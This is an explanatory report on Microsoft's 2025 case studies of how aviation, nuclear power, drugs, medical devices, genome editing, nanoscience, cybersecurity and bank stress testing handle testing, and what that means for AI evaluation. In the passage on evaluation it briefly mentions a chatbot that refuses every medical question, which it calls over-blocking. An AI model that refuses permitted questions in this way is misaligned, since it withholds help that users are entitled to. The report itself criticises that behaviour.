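# Microsoft's 2025 case studies on testing in other industries and their lessons for AI

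## What are the case studies, and why did Microsoft commission them?

In June 2025 Microsoft published eight case studies on how other industries and sciences test risky technologies. Outside experts wrote them for the company's Office of Responsible AI, which sets Microsoft's internal rules for AI and works on public policy. The case studies cover civil aviation, nuclear energy, pharmaceuticals, medical devices, genome editing, nanoscience, cybersecurity and the stress testing of banks. An accompanying podcast series ran in June and July, and in August Microsoft published its own white paper, which synthesizes the case studies and makes recommendations for policymakers.

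The case studies concern questions that anyone who wants to rely on an AI product, or regulate one, has to answer: what to test, who should test it, at what stage of its life, by what method and, more awkwardly, whether the results are reliable. Amanda Craig Deckard and Chad Atalla, a policy director and an applied scientist at Microsoft, posed these questions in the blog post that opened the series, *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025), and noted that earlier technologies had raised them too. Other fields have long experience of managing dangerous technology, so governance "is not a blank slate", as Microsoft puts it on the website of its podcast, *AI Testing and Evaluation*.

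Two American research groups had already sought lessons for AI in other industries. In the autumn of 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Center for a New American Security held workshops on how several industries had developed their standards. CSET's *Repurposing the Wheel* (2023) came out of those workshops.

### From global institutions to testing

Microsoft's own project began with a broader question that some policymakers raised after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, which was whether AI needed its own version of the International Atomic Energy Agency or of the body that sets standards for civil aviation. In October 2023 Microsoft brought people who had studied such institutions or worked in them to its Redmond campus for a day. In May 2024 it published their chapters and its own reflections as an e-book, *Global Governance*. The chapters cover the aviation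 and nuclear agencies, the physics laboratory CERN, the UN's climate science panel and the bodies that coordinate financial rules. Microsoft concluded that asking which functions AI governance needs, such as setting standards or building scientific consensus, was more useful than asking which institution AI should copy.

Smith and Crampton (2024), Microsoft's president and its chief responsible AI officer, wrote in *Global governance* that the company had hosted or joined more than a dozen discussions of the e-book by September 2024. Several participants suggested adding pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity. In the opening episode of Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Craig Deckard recalled the same request and said that her team also wanted a narrower problem than the governance of AI in general. The team chose testing because many policymakers were already asking what it would take to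 trust AI systems.

Aviation, nuclear energy and finance carried over from the e-book. The origin of the other five fields is slightly less clear. In the opening episode of Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Craig Deckard said that genome editing came to mind when the team read the literature, and that nanoscience followed from a search for other general-purpose technologies, meaning those with many uses and risks that depend on the use. In the closing episode, she credited all the added fields to outside feedback. Her earlier account is more specific and probably more accurate for genome editing and nanoscience.

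When the experts met in December 2024, the organisers first asked how each field defines its risks and where it sets its thresholds, the levels of risk that require action. Craig Deckard told Microsoft's listeners that experts from fields built around one kind of product, such as aviation, answered quickly. Those from genome editing and nanoscience could not, because the answer depended on what the technique was used for. Her policy team met the next day to discuss which field AI should follow, and found that none fitted perfectly.

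Microsoft released the case studies, the blog post and the introductory podcast episode on 23 June 2025, although its podcast notes date the papers on drugs and medical devices to January. Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation* (2025) then ran weekly, with episodes on genome editing on 30 June, drugs and devices on 7 July, and cybersecurity on 14 July, and Craig Deckard's closing reflections on 21 July. The other four fields had no episode. In the three episodes on particular fields, a Microsoft employee followed the outside guests and applied their remarks to AI, so each episode contains both the experts' accounts and Microsoft's reading of them. The outside guest on cybersecurity was Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who did not write the cybersecurity paper.

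Microsoft published the white paper, *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, on 11 August 2025. Part 1 draws lessons from the case studies, Part 2 surveys existing efforts to improve AI evaluation, and Part 3 makes recommendations for policymakers.

### The eight papers and their authors

The case studies share a main title, *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, but the word "test" means different things in them. In Paul Alp's study of aircraft, a test is mainly a way to show an aviation authority that a design meets the rules. Pablo Cantero and colleagues describe something similar in nuclear energy, and add that operators also test to keep their facilities available. Daniel Benamouzig and Daniel Carpenter describe experiments that determine whether a company may sell a drug, an arrangement they call approval regulation. Mateo Aboy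 and Timo Minssen describe the testing of medical devices, from bench tests to data from actual use.

Kathryn Judge explains that in a bank stress test, a regulator uses a model to work out how a bank would fare in an imagined recession, rather than examining a product. Stewart Baker reviews sixty years of attempts to secure computers by setting standards and testing against them, and calls the result "at best a partial success". Alta Charo and Andy Greenfield face a different difficulty because genome editing is a technique that can be used for both crop breeding and gene therapy. Jennifer Dionne faces a similar difficulty with nanomaterials, which are used in computer chips, medicines and clothing.

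| Field | Authors | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | Alp | Aviation lawyer |
| Nuclear energy | Cantero and colleagues | Five specialists from the nuclear field |
| Pharmaceuticals | Benamouzig and Carpenter | Sociologist at Sciences Po in Paris; professor of government at Harvard who studies the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Medical devices | Aboy and Minssen | Cambridge researcher in law and biomedical innovation; law professor at Copenhagen |
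| Genome editing | Charo and Greenfield | Emerita professor of law and bioethics at Wisconsin–Madison and former FDA adviser; geneticist |
| Nanoscience | Dionne | Materials scientist at Stanford |
| Cybersecurity | Baker | Lawyer, former general counsel of the US National Security Agency |
| Bank stress testing | Judge | Law professor at Columbia |

Many of the people on this list are lawyers or scholars of regulation, so the papers tend to focus on the rules around testing. They will probably be less useful to readers looking for laboratory procedures to copy.

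Microsoft calls the authors independent, and they wrote the accounts of the eight fields, but Microsoft chose the fields and wrote the synthesis. It picked genome editing and nanoscience because it had already noticed that they resembled AI, so the lessons it later draws from them about general-purpose technologies partly reflect that choice.

### What an AI evaluation is

Microsoft defines an AI evaluation as a methodical check of how well an AI system works, what it can do, where it is weak and what effects it might have. It takes this definition from the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a synthesis of research on advanced AI. The definition includes audits, benchmarks (fixed sets of scored questions or tasks) and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave).

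Testing and evaluation are strictly different activities, though in practice people use the terms almost interchangeably. In the July episode of Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation* on drugs and devices, Atalla described evaluation as a judgement based on evidence, and a test as one source of that evidence. If a model answers 80 percent of a set of medical questions correctly, that score is a test result. Deciding whether the score is good enough for a hospital is an evaluation, and it requires much more than the score itself. NIST, the US standards agency, has outlined a standard that would separate the two terms and explain which objectives suit each method.

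Regulators largely want evaluations to estimate risk, which combines the probability of an event with the severity of its effects on people. A laboratory can measure how often a chatbot produces a certain kind of answer, but learning how those answers affect people requires interviews, questionnaires and long-term studies of users. Atalla acknowledged that few researchers were doing that work in 2025. They mostly recorded the chatbot's behaviour and assumed that harm would follow. A safety score alone can also mislead, because a chatbot that refused every question about medicine would look very safe but help nobody. Atalla therefore wanted developers to track such "over-blocking" as well.

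Two further distinctions recur throughout the series, the first of which is between the model and the product. A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product, and companies often build many products on the same one. Model evaluation tests the model by itself, while system evaluation tests the complete product, including its instructions, data sources and safeguards, in the setting where people will use it. Atalla's example was a model that a company builds into Outlook to help people write emails. Until someone has that product in mind, testers can check only the model's basic attributes. After that, they know roughly who will use it and for what task, so they can check whether the assistant misstates what a correspondent wrote or puts something confidential into a reply.

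Models need evaluation as well as the systems built on them. A model should be tested for whether it can help someone produce a chemical weapon before any company builds on it. Few AI developers have the expertise to run that sort of test, so Atalla would bring in outside chemists and biologists. But in 2025 most of the attention had gone to models. In the closing episode of Microsoft's podcast, Craig Deckard said that good practice was even less developed for testing systems than for testing models.

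The other distinction is between pre-deployment testing, done before a company sells or uses a product, and post-deployment monitoring, which tracks the product's effects and failures once people are using it. The email assistant shows why neither can replace the other. Testers can try it on thousands of sample messages before release, but they have to guess what users will ask of it. They can't see whether people still read the drafts before sending them until after release, when a bad draft may already have gone out. Craig Deckard thought that AI needs both kinds of work, but that money and staff are limited, so a rule that emphasizes one will tend to leave the other short of resources.

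### Why generative AI is hard to test

Ordinary software usually comes with a specification that defines the correct output for a given input, so a tester can check whether the program produces it. Older machine learning was similar. Atalla gave the example of a system that identifies whether a traffic light in a picture is red, yellow or green. A tester can evaluate it by running it on pictures labeled with the right answers and counting how many it gets right.

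Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, lacks most of the features that make this easy. Users can type anything, so no list of test questions can cover everything they will ask. The output may be several paragraphs long, and two good answers to the same question may not share a single sentence. Graders have to consider accuracy, tone, completeness and possible harm, and they can easily disagree. The same model may also be used to draft a letter or to explain a diagnosis, so someone testing it before release doesn't know which tasks it will need to do well or how serious a mistake would be.

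The claims that people want to test are often vague as well. Atalla's example is the claim that a system reasons at a human level. Two people can agree with that claim but mean different things by it, and neither can observe "reasoning" directly. Social scientists have worked with such concepts for decades, in educational testing for instance, and Atalla and colleagues at Microsoft, Michigan and Stanford proposed borrowing their methods. In their four-level framework, researchers start from the broad idea, define it explicitly, build an instrument that fits the definition, and only then take measurements.

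To measure mathematical reasoning, researchers must decide what counts as reasoning before they choose any problems. They must then decide how to mark an answer, including whether a correct result with a faulty argument passes, and how to combine the marks into one number. Two laboratories that make different choices can both publish a score for mathematical reasoning without having measured the same thing, so a buyer who compares the scores learns very little. Atalla expected a flood of "competing, conflicting, and largely meaningless AI evaluations" unless these choices received more attention.

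Older industries may not be able to help. The US National Academies, advising the Air Force in 2023, warned that established ways of testing aircraft and missiles do not translate directly to AI, because it learns from data, behaves probabilistically and produces results in ways that are hard to see. That is a good reason not to copy test procedures, but a weaker objection to studying how much a regulator should demand before release, or how to divide the work between companies and outside testers. The case studies are mostly about questions of that sort.

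When Microsoft launched the series, it reported that the eight fields handle testing differently. Civil aviation, nuclear energy, pharmaceuticals and medical devices require strict testing before anyone may use the product. Cybersecurity and bank stress testing take a more adaptive approach, while genome editing and nanoscience fit the testing to each use.

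## How do aviation, nuclear power, drugs and medical devices test for safety?

The four strict fields require companies to show very different things before people can use their products. An aircraft maker mostly shows that a design meets rules it agreed with the regulator years earlier. A drug company has to experiment on people to find out whether its product has any effect. Microsoft says these regimes offer strong assurance but require considerable time and resources, and notes that many of them grew out of well-documented failures.

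### Aircraft

In his study for Microsoft, Alp lists four purposes of testing aircraft. Engineers test to develop a design, and then to verify that it works and is robust. The manufacturer also tests to show an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design complies with its regulations. Once production begins, the manufacturer tests the aircraft it builds to check that they match the approved design and are safe to fly.

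By the time a prototype aircraft flies, the FAA and the company developing it have largely settled what will count as proof that it meets the rules. When the company applies for a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design, the agency works out which rules on airworthiness, noise and emissions the aircraft must meet. These rules are called the certification basis. The company then drafts plans stating whether it will show compliance with each rule by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the agency checks that these methods are technically sound before the main testing begins.

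The company runs the ground and flight tests, the FAA monitors them, and the design may go through several rounds of changes. A new type usually takes five to nine years to certify, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Certification of Advanced Air Mobility (AAM) Aircraft* (2026). The type certificate covers only the design. To build aircraft in quantity, the company also needs a production certificate, for which the FAA examines its factory and quality controls. Each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. If a defect turns up in service, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive requiring operators to correct it.

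Electric air taxis test this system because they don't fit the existing rules. Most take off like helicopters and cruise like aeroplanes, and the FAA has no airworthiness standards written for that class. So it borrows many requirements from the rules for small aeroplanes and adds special conditions for each design. The Congressional Research Service noted that the FAA had not certified any air taxis by July 2026. Congress was then considering bills to make the agency set timelines and explain its criteria more openly.

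### What flight testing cannot show

Designers of large airliners conventionally aim for no more than about one catastrophic failure of a given kind per billion flight hours. No flight test programme could demonstrate that a design meets this target.

Suppose that failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is then e^(−λn). If testers have seen none, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is the value of λ at which a clean run would have had only a 5 percent chance:

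e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Ten thousand hours without a failure would therefore support only a claim that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000 per hour, which is 300,000 times the limit of one in a billion. To support a claim that the rate is within the limit, testers would need about three billion failure-free hours, which would take a single aircraft flying day and night some 340,000 years.

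Aircraft manufacturers calculate the risk of catastrophic failure from how often individual parts fail and which combinations of failures would be catastrophic. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Testers can support the figure for each computer with 300,000 failure-free hours, spread over many units on a bench. Alp notes that companies may also show compliance through analysis, inspection, system architecture or earlier findings of compliance, although testing remains central. For the 737-10, the largest version of the 737 MAX, Boeing's *The 737 MAX certification testing you don’t see* (2026) mentions tens of thousands of hours of analysis alongside the flight tests.

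The weak point in such a calculation is the assumption that the two computers fail independently. If one faulty sensor feeds both computers, or both run the same faulty software, multiplying their failure rates gives a far too low estimate of the chance that both fail. Testing each computer on its own for longer won't reveal the mistake.

### Delegation and the 737 MAX

The FAA's certification service has a little over 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other staff, which is probably far too few to check every detail of every aircraft. The law lets it delegate some of this work. Some delegates are individual specialists whom the FAA approves but manufacturers may pay. Others are teams of the manufacturer's own employees, working under an Organization Designation Authorization. These teams can manage a certification programme and issue airworthiness certificates, but not original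 type certificates. The FAA says it has "never allowed companies to police themselves" and argues that delegation multiplies its expertise.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a hard case for that argument. Boeing applied in 2012 for an amended type certificate, which covers a changed version of an approved design, and the FAA completed the certification in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor.

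FAA engineers and pilots had tested the flight-control system, including MCAS, in the air. But a flight test shows how a system behaves only in the conditions that testers choose, and they can't test for a dangerous failure they haven't thought of.

In 2020 Congress passed a law that reformed aircraft certification and required the FAA to convene a panel of 24 experts on Boeing's safety culture. In February 2024 the panel made 53 recommendations to the company and the agency. At a U.S. Senate hearing later that year, a senator cited the disconnect the panel had observed between Boeing's senior leaders and its frontline employees, as well as news reports that the FAA had found 97 instances of Boeing products failing to meet its standards. The FAA had meanwhile ordered manufacturers to investigate and report any interference with employees who do the agency's work. Those employees need the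 protection because the company they are checking pays their salaries.

The agency still delegates work to Boeing. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some of these aircraft in alternate weeks. After eight months, the FAA (2026) had seen comparable findings on production quality from both, and in July 2026 it returned the whole task to Boeing.

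The alternating weeks were a sensible experiment, though Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing their work with its own. The results concern whether the factory follows the design. They provide little evidence about delegated checks of the design itself, and MCAS was a design fault, so even correctly built aircraft had it.

Tighter certification has also taken time. The 737-10 first flew in 2021 and was due to enter service in 2023, but Boeing now expects the first deliveries in 2027. Sampson, writing in *Aerospace Testing International*, attributes the delay partly to design changes and stricter requirements after the crashes.

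### Nuclear reactors

In their study for Microsoft, Cantero and colleagues distinguish prescriptive regulations, which define how to do something, from performance-based ones, which set a limit on risk and let the designer decide how to stay within it.

A standard from ISO (2022), the international standards body, is an example of the prescriptive approach. It sets the minimum physics tests for a pressurised water reactor after refuelling, to check that the new core behaves as its designers calculated. The standard isn't a law, but an operator following it can't skip a test it considers unnecessary. A performance-based rule might instead cap the chance of serious core damage at, say, one in 10,000 per year and accept any design that meets the cap. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out to write an optional performance-based framework, Part 53, for advanced reactors.

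Freedom to choose a design makes its safety harder to prove. By the formula used for aircraft, testers would need about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage to support a claim that the chance of core damage is one in 10,000 per year. As in aviation, the designer has to rely on an analysis of how components might fail together. A prescriptive rule is easier to check, but it may fit badly with a reactor design its drafters didn't anticipate.

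Much of the physical testing is done to check the analysis. Suppliers and operators test components and systems, some before they reach the site. The operator then tests the assembled plant during commissioning, the last step before operation. The World Association of Nuclear Operators' *Independent Oversight of Commissioning in Nuclear New Build Projects* (2024) describes commissioning as often the last opportunity to check critical design elements and construction quality. It recommends dedicated oversight of the work, from single components to integrated systems.

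Nuclear plant operators can test the assumptions behind a safety calculation without melting a core. For example, they can measure whether a pump delivers the flow that the calculation assumed. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide, *Commissioning for Nuclear Power Plants*, recommends using commissioning to verify assumptions and safety margins while the plant stays in a safe condition. Operators may count a test done elsewhere, but they have to justify applying its result to the equipment as installed and connected on site, because a pump that passed at the factory may behave differently once it shares pipes and power with other equipment.

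The operator runs these tests, and the regulator can judge them in stages. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's consultation draft of *REGDOC-2.3.1, Commissioning of Reactor Facilities* divides commissioning into four phases with regulatory hold points, where the operator needs the regulator's agreement to continue. Testing carries on after the plant starts up, including after each refuelling.

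### Drugs

Drug regulators depend much more on experiments than aviation and nuclear regulators do. Engineers can calculate a good deal about an aircraft or a reactor before they build it, but nobody can reliably calculate how a new molecule will affect the human body.

The AI Now Institute's *Premarket assessment* explains that before an American company tests a drug on people, it must apply to the FDA with its study design and animal data. Carpenter described the usual three phases of human trials on Microsoft's podcast. In phase 1, people without the disease take the drug, and researchers look mainly for toxicity. In phase 2, researchers give it to patients, often comparing them with others who don't receive it, and begin to look for benefits. Phase 3 consists of large randomised trials, which assign the drug by chance so that other differences between the groups tend to even out. Companies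 run these trials, and the FDA judges the results.

The FDA approves a drug for a particular disease or condition, dose, and method of administration. Trials therefore help establish how the benefit changes with the dose and at what point a higher dose stops being worthwhile. To add a second disease to the label, a company must supply more evidence.

Congress required proof that drugs were safe well before it required proof that they worked, both times after a disaster. In 1937 a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it without testing it on animals or people. More than 100 people died. The FDA could seize the product only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol, as Junod recounts in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*. A 1938 law required companies to submit safety data before selling a new drug, but they could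 start selling it if the agency didn't respond within 60 days. After the thalidomide disaster of 1961, Congress also required "substantial evidence" of efficacy.

Even a harmless drug can kill if patients take it instead of one that works. Junod describes Banbar, a mixture of milk sugar and horsetail that its maker sold as a cure for diabetes when insulin was already available. When the government charged him with fraud in the 1930s, he produced letters from grateful customers. Officials matched some of the letters with death certificates showing that the same people had died of diabetes. He won anyway, because the court found that he hadn't intended to deceive anyone.

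Carpenter's defence of the FDA starts from the same difficulty, that patients and even doctors can't tell from a few recoveries whether a drug works. Finding out takes expensive trials, and companies have a reason to pay for them because the FDA can block a drug's sale. Without that veto, Carpenter argues, drugs would still be sold, but there would be fewer randomised trials, less rigorous evidence and less confidence among the people taking them. He would like the debate to focus more on confidence and less on speed versus safety. Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the project behind the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), similarly argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

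According to Junod's history, the American Medical Association began evaluating drugs in 1905 and awarded a voluntary seal of acceptance. Its experts wanted to rely on clinical studies but lacked the money to fund them and the authority to require them.

Good trials can happen without a veto, though. After the Second World War, British researchers randomly assigned tuberculosis patients to receive streptomycin or not. They could justify this because the government couldn't afford enough of the drug for everyone. Governments can also pay for trials directly. Carpenter's narrower claim, that companies would run fewer rigorous trials if they could sell their products without them, seems hard to dispute.

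The veto means that some drugs arrive late and others never arrive, because the likely profit doesn't cover the cost of testing. One response has been to accept surrogate endpoints, early measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. A cancer trial might measure tumour size instead of waiting to see who survives. This saves years, but a drug can shrink a tumour without prolonging anyone's life. Carpenter is open to more such approvals, and perhaps to smaller phase 3 trials, provided somebody follows up.

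In the closing episode of Microsoft's podcast, Craig Deckard reported experts' concern that post-market testing "does not always actually happen", even where regulators require it. The experts blamed incentives that centre on approval, and regulators' limited resources for enforcement. She gave no completion rate, so the size of the problem is uncertain. A drug company needs to complete the required studies before approval to sell its drug, but afterwards it already has the revenue, and an unfavourable result could take that away.

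### Medical devices

The World Health Organization estimates that there are about two million kinds of medical device, including tongue depressors, pacemakers and some software. They are too varied for a single testing route, so regulators sort them largely by risk and intended use. Minssen told Microsoft's listeners that manufacturers, independent laboratories and regulators all do some of the testing.

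The United States sorts medical devices into three risk classes, from I to III, and the FDA names three routes by which AI devices reach the market. The least demanding is 510(k) clearance, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, is for high-risk devices and usually requires clinical evidence.

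For class II devices, the FDA can add special controls for particular hazards. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) gives the example of software that analyses pictures from a swallowed camera capsule. The controls for this software address risks including algorithm failure and false positives.

Minssen said trials of high-risk devices can take years and cost millions of dollars, which keeps out some small firms. He also thought regulators sometimes demand too much testing of low-risk devices, and that fixed requirements may not suit AI diagnostics well. But he defended strict testing for devices that sustain life, sit inside the body or use new materials or mechanisms, as long as regulators have the staff and money to enforce the rules.

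The FDA's list of authorised AI devices, which the agency cautions is not comprehensive, had 1,614 entries in September 2026. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, counted 1,553 that had come through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. The heavy use of 510(k) helps to explain why Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, and only three to evaluations of outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital.

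Companies may still have tested the rest. Lunde searched a trial registry and published papers, so the count could miss unpublished tests submitted to the FDA. A company can also measure how accurately software reads a scan without following patients for years. Still, the figures suggest a limit to Carpenter's argument about the veto. The FDA controls entry to the market for these devices too, yet few have gone through anything like a phase 3 trial. Companies produce the evidence that the regulator demands, which for a 510(k) clearance is mainly evidence that the device is equivalent to an older product.

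Software can change after the FDA has authorised it, and a significant change would ordinarily require a new submission. In a predetermined change control plan, a company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what effects they might have. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the company can make those changes without a new submission for each one. IntuitionLabs' *FDA's AI Medical Device List* (2025) dates the agency's final guidance on such plans to August 2025.

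Such a plan can cover only changes that the company foresees. For algorithms that keep learning, Minssen wanted quick communication between developers and regulators, and monitoring that detects changes in use. He pointed out that data from use might justify moving a device into a lower risk category as well as a higher one.

As of September 2026, the FDA had authorised no medical device that uses generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Some may have been missed, since the FDA, in its list *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, still encourages companies to disclose language-model functions so that a future update can identify them. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked how it should assess the risks of generative AI devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

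## Why is genome editing regulated by its uses, and does that suit AI?

In genome editing, a scientist uses an enzyme to cut DNA at a chosen place. The cell then repairs the cut, which deletes, changes or replaces some of the DNA there. Drug and device regulators usually know what a product is for when they decide how much evidence to demand. Genome editing has no single purpose on which to base that decision, because the same technique can produce a hardier crop, a hornless cow or a treatment for a blood disorder.

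### Hazard and risk

On Microsoft's podcast, Charo distinguished hazards, the things that can go wrong, from risks, which also depend on likelihood and severity. Her main example of a hazard is an off-target edit, in which the enzyme changes DNA in the wrong place. Even a correct edit can interact unexpectedly with other genes. These hazards come with the technique, but the risk depends on what the scientist is editing and why.

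In *The societal opportunities and challenges of genome editing*, Carroll and Charo (2015) call off-target edits a modest hazard in laboratory organisms, because researchers can compare several separately edited animals, breed out stray changes, and put the normal gene back to check their conclusions. They can't do any of this with a patient, who may carry the edit for life.

A low error rate per cell is poor evidence of a low risk to the patient. If an enzyme makes a harmful stray cut in one cell per million, a patient who receives 200 million edited cells will get about 200 with the error, and those 200 may multiply. Something similar happened in trials of an older gene therapy for a severe immune deficiency, which used a virus to carry a working gene into bone marrow cells. In a very small share of the cells, the virus inserted itself near a gene that can cause cancer. Those cells outgrew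 the others once back in the body, and several patients developed leukaemia. Carroll and Charo think genome editing is less prone to this particular accident because it doesn't insert genes at random places.

### Three uses of one technique

In the 1980s, American policymakers debated whether to regulate biotechnology itself, whatever its purpose, or to regulate its products under the laws that already covered similar products. They chose to regulate the products, in a policy known as the Coordinated Framework. Charo summarizes the approach as "we regulate the things that use genome editing". Carroll and Charo explain that the method of production matters only where it affects something that existing law already requires an agency to consider. For an engineered plant, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) considers whether it spreads or competes like a pest, and the Environmental Protection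 Agency (EPA) examines any pesticide the plant produces.

In the European Union, by contrast, the use of genetic engineering triggers special requirements, such as labelling, even if the product is no different from a conventional one. So the lesson Microsoft takes from genome editing comes largely from the United States.

Review begins with laboratory work. At most American universities, scientists who want to do research with modern biotechnology must first go to an Institutional Biosafety Committee, which looks for dangers they haven't anticipated. Ordinary laboratory rules also apply.

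A gene therapy for sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, goes through further reviews. During the research, institutional review boards check that participants are suitable and understand what they are agreeing to. The FDA oversees the human trials, as for other new drugs, and decides whether the company may sell the treatment. Its review covers long-term effects, including off-target changes. Carroll and Charo expected the most practical therapies to edit cells outside the body. This makes checking easier because a laboratory can confirm the edit before a doctor returns the cells to the patient.

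The third use, a mosquito edited so that it can't transmit dengue fever, exposed a gap in regulation. The EPA and the USDA are the main agencies that oversee releases into the environment, but the FDA also had a claim to jurisdiction. It had no rules for edited animals, and it took a long time to work out that it could treat the DNA used to alter an animal as a veterinary drug. That settled which tests and permissions a company needs before sale and what monitoring it must do afterwards. The approach makes reasonable sense for a pig but less for a mosquito, which is edited to protect people from the insect. According to Charo, the mosquito didn't clearly belong to any one agency, and the USDA and the FDA took a while to agree on how to share responsibility.

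Mosquitoes also cross borders, so a country that releases them near one needs its neighbour to have compatible rules on whether to allow the release and how to monitor the results. Charo said much of this coordination remained to be done.

### Permission first or withdrawal later

Unlike a new drug, most food made of familiar ingredients can go on sale in the United States without the FDA's approval, and the agency can take it off the market if a problem appears. Charo attributes the difference to experience. New drugs are usually less familiar than existing products and can do more harm if they are toxic or ineffective.

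Regulators apply the same reasoning to edited products. A company can sell a bioengineered food that is basically the same as an existing one after notifying the government, but a novel food has to go through a long review. Charo saw the USDA starting to make a similar distinction for edited animals. Hornless dairy cattle would probably count as familiar, because editing can copy the gene variant that makes some beef cattle naturally hornless into dairy breeds without adding any other DNA. Farmers could get the same result by crossing the breeds, but it would take many generations to recover the qualities of a good dairy cow.

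Withdrawing a product is a reasonable safeguard only if somebody can get it back, as when a shop clears a food from its shelves. Nobody can recall genome-edited mosquitoes once they have bred in the wild.

### Nanoscience, cybersecurity and banks

Nanoscience resembles genome editing most closely. Materials behave differently at very small scales, partly because small particles have much more surface for their weight. A gram of particles ten nanometres wide has 100,000 times the surface area of a gram of one-millimetre grains. In her study for Microsoft, Dionne describes uses including batteries, building materials, cosmetics and drug delivery. Craig Deckard concluded from the study that the risk varies with how each product delivers its particles and how people use it. Particles in a medicine are meant to enter the body, for example, while almost nobody is exposed to particles sealed inside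 a computer chip. American regulators therefore send each product through the usual process for its type, but that process may not check for the properties that materials gain at small scales. American food regulation largely does not address nanotechnology, whereas the EU considers its use along the whole supply chain.

Cybersecurity has to deal with attackers who adapt. In his study for Microsoft, Baker traces the problem to the 1960s, when several people could first use one computer at the same time and military customers wanted to protect classified data from the other users. He thinks testing against standards, despite its failures, is still the closest thing to a solution. Martin told Microsoft's listeners that evidence about which defences work is very hard to find. He would use standards to get 80 or 90 percent of the way and then rely on judgement, and he would ask much less of a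 small business than of a company that runs critical services. Much testing also happens after release. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, independent researchers look for flaws in products and report them to the companies that can fix them. Some companies pay for these reports through bug bounties. Craig Deckard, who raised this example, suggested that these practices may have developed because the software industry put less emphasis on testing before sale.

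A stress test estimates how much capital, the equity that absorbs losses, a bank would have left after an imagined recession. If the bank would have too little, the regulator usually makes it limit dividends or share buybacks. In her study for Microsoft, Judge explains that the first tests, in early 2009, produced credible information about which banks were healthy. Regulators could risk bad news because Congress had already provided $700 billion, which the Treasury could use to rescue banks that failed the test and couldn't raise money elsewhere. American Action Forum's *The Evolution of Bank Stress Testing* explains that American tests now carry a direct penalty, since a bank that loses more capital in the test must hold more of it the following year. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026), a research centre at the London School of Economics, would like supervisors to make more use of exploratory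 scenarios and of reverse stress tests, which start from a bank's failure and work back to possible causes.

Microsoft describes cybersecurity and bank stress testing as fields where tests may provide insight into risk rather than mainly trigger enforcement. Judge's account supports only part of that, since a bad result costs a bank's shareholders money. Companies also sometimes prefer binding rules. Martin recalled that around 2018 British telecoms firms asked the government to put its security requests into law, because their boards wanted to know whether competitors had to take the same expensive measures. Without a law, competitors did not have to.

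### Judging AI by its use

The experts on genome editing and nanoscience couldn't name general risk thresholds, and Microsoft concludes that risk is easier to assess once somebody has chosen a use. For example, a company could use the same language model to summarise meetings and to rank job applicants. The model may make false statements in both products, but in the second they could keep an applicant from getting a job.

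Daniel Kluttz, who leads Microsoft's Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies programme, called Charo's remarks "music to my ears". Since 2019 the company has run a Sensitive Uses review for its higher-risk AI systems. While a product team is still designing a system, it has to consider whether any reasonably foreseeable use or misuse could:

- affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life
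- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- harm human rights.

If so, the team must notify the Office of Responsible AI. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the company's filing under an international reporting scheme, also states this requirement. Kluttz's staff then decide whether the project belongs in the programme. If it does, they work with the team and write requirements for that use, in addition to the rules for all of Microsoft's AI. Like the regulators Charo described, they look less closely at a new version of something familiar than at something novel.

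Some of these reviews have led to standing rules. Microsoft sells certain higher-risk AI services to developers, who build products on them. Kluttz's team first assessed these services in depth and later moved them into a programme called Limited Access. Under this programme, Microsoft wants to know who its customers are and what they plan to do, and it uses technical controls to restrict customers to those uses or to alert Microsoft to worrying ones.

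Microsoft's review shows that a company can organise its oversight around uses. It is weaker evidence about regulation, because Microsoft is reviewing its own products, whereas a drug company has to persuade the FDA. Limited Access also depends on Microsoft running the service, which lets it monitor customers and cut them off. Kluttz said that genome editing is "not a one-to-one analogy" for AI, which has separate layers for the model, the platform and the application.

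### Hazards that come with the model

Some hazards of an AI model exist before anyone builds a product with it. If a model can find and exploit software flaws or help someone make a weapon, every product built on it has that ability unless a safeguard blocks it. A regulator can wait for a particular use only if the risk stays low in the meantime. That is plausible while the developer controls access to the model, but much less so once the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model without saying what it is for, and the developer can't recall the copies.

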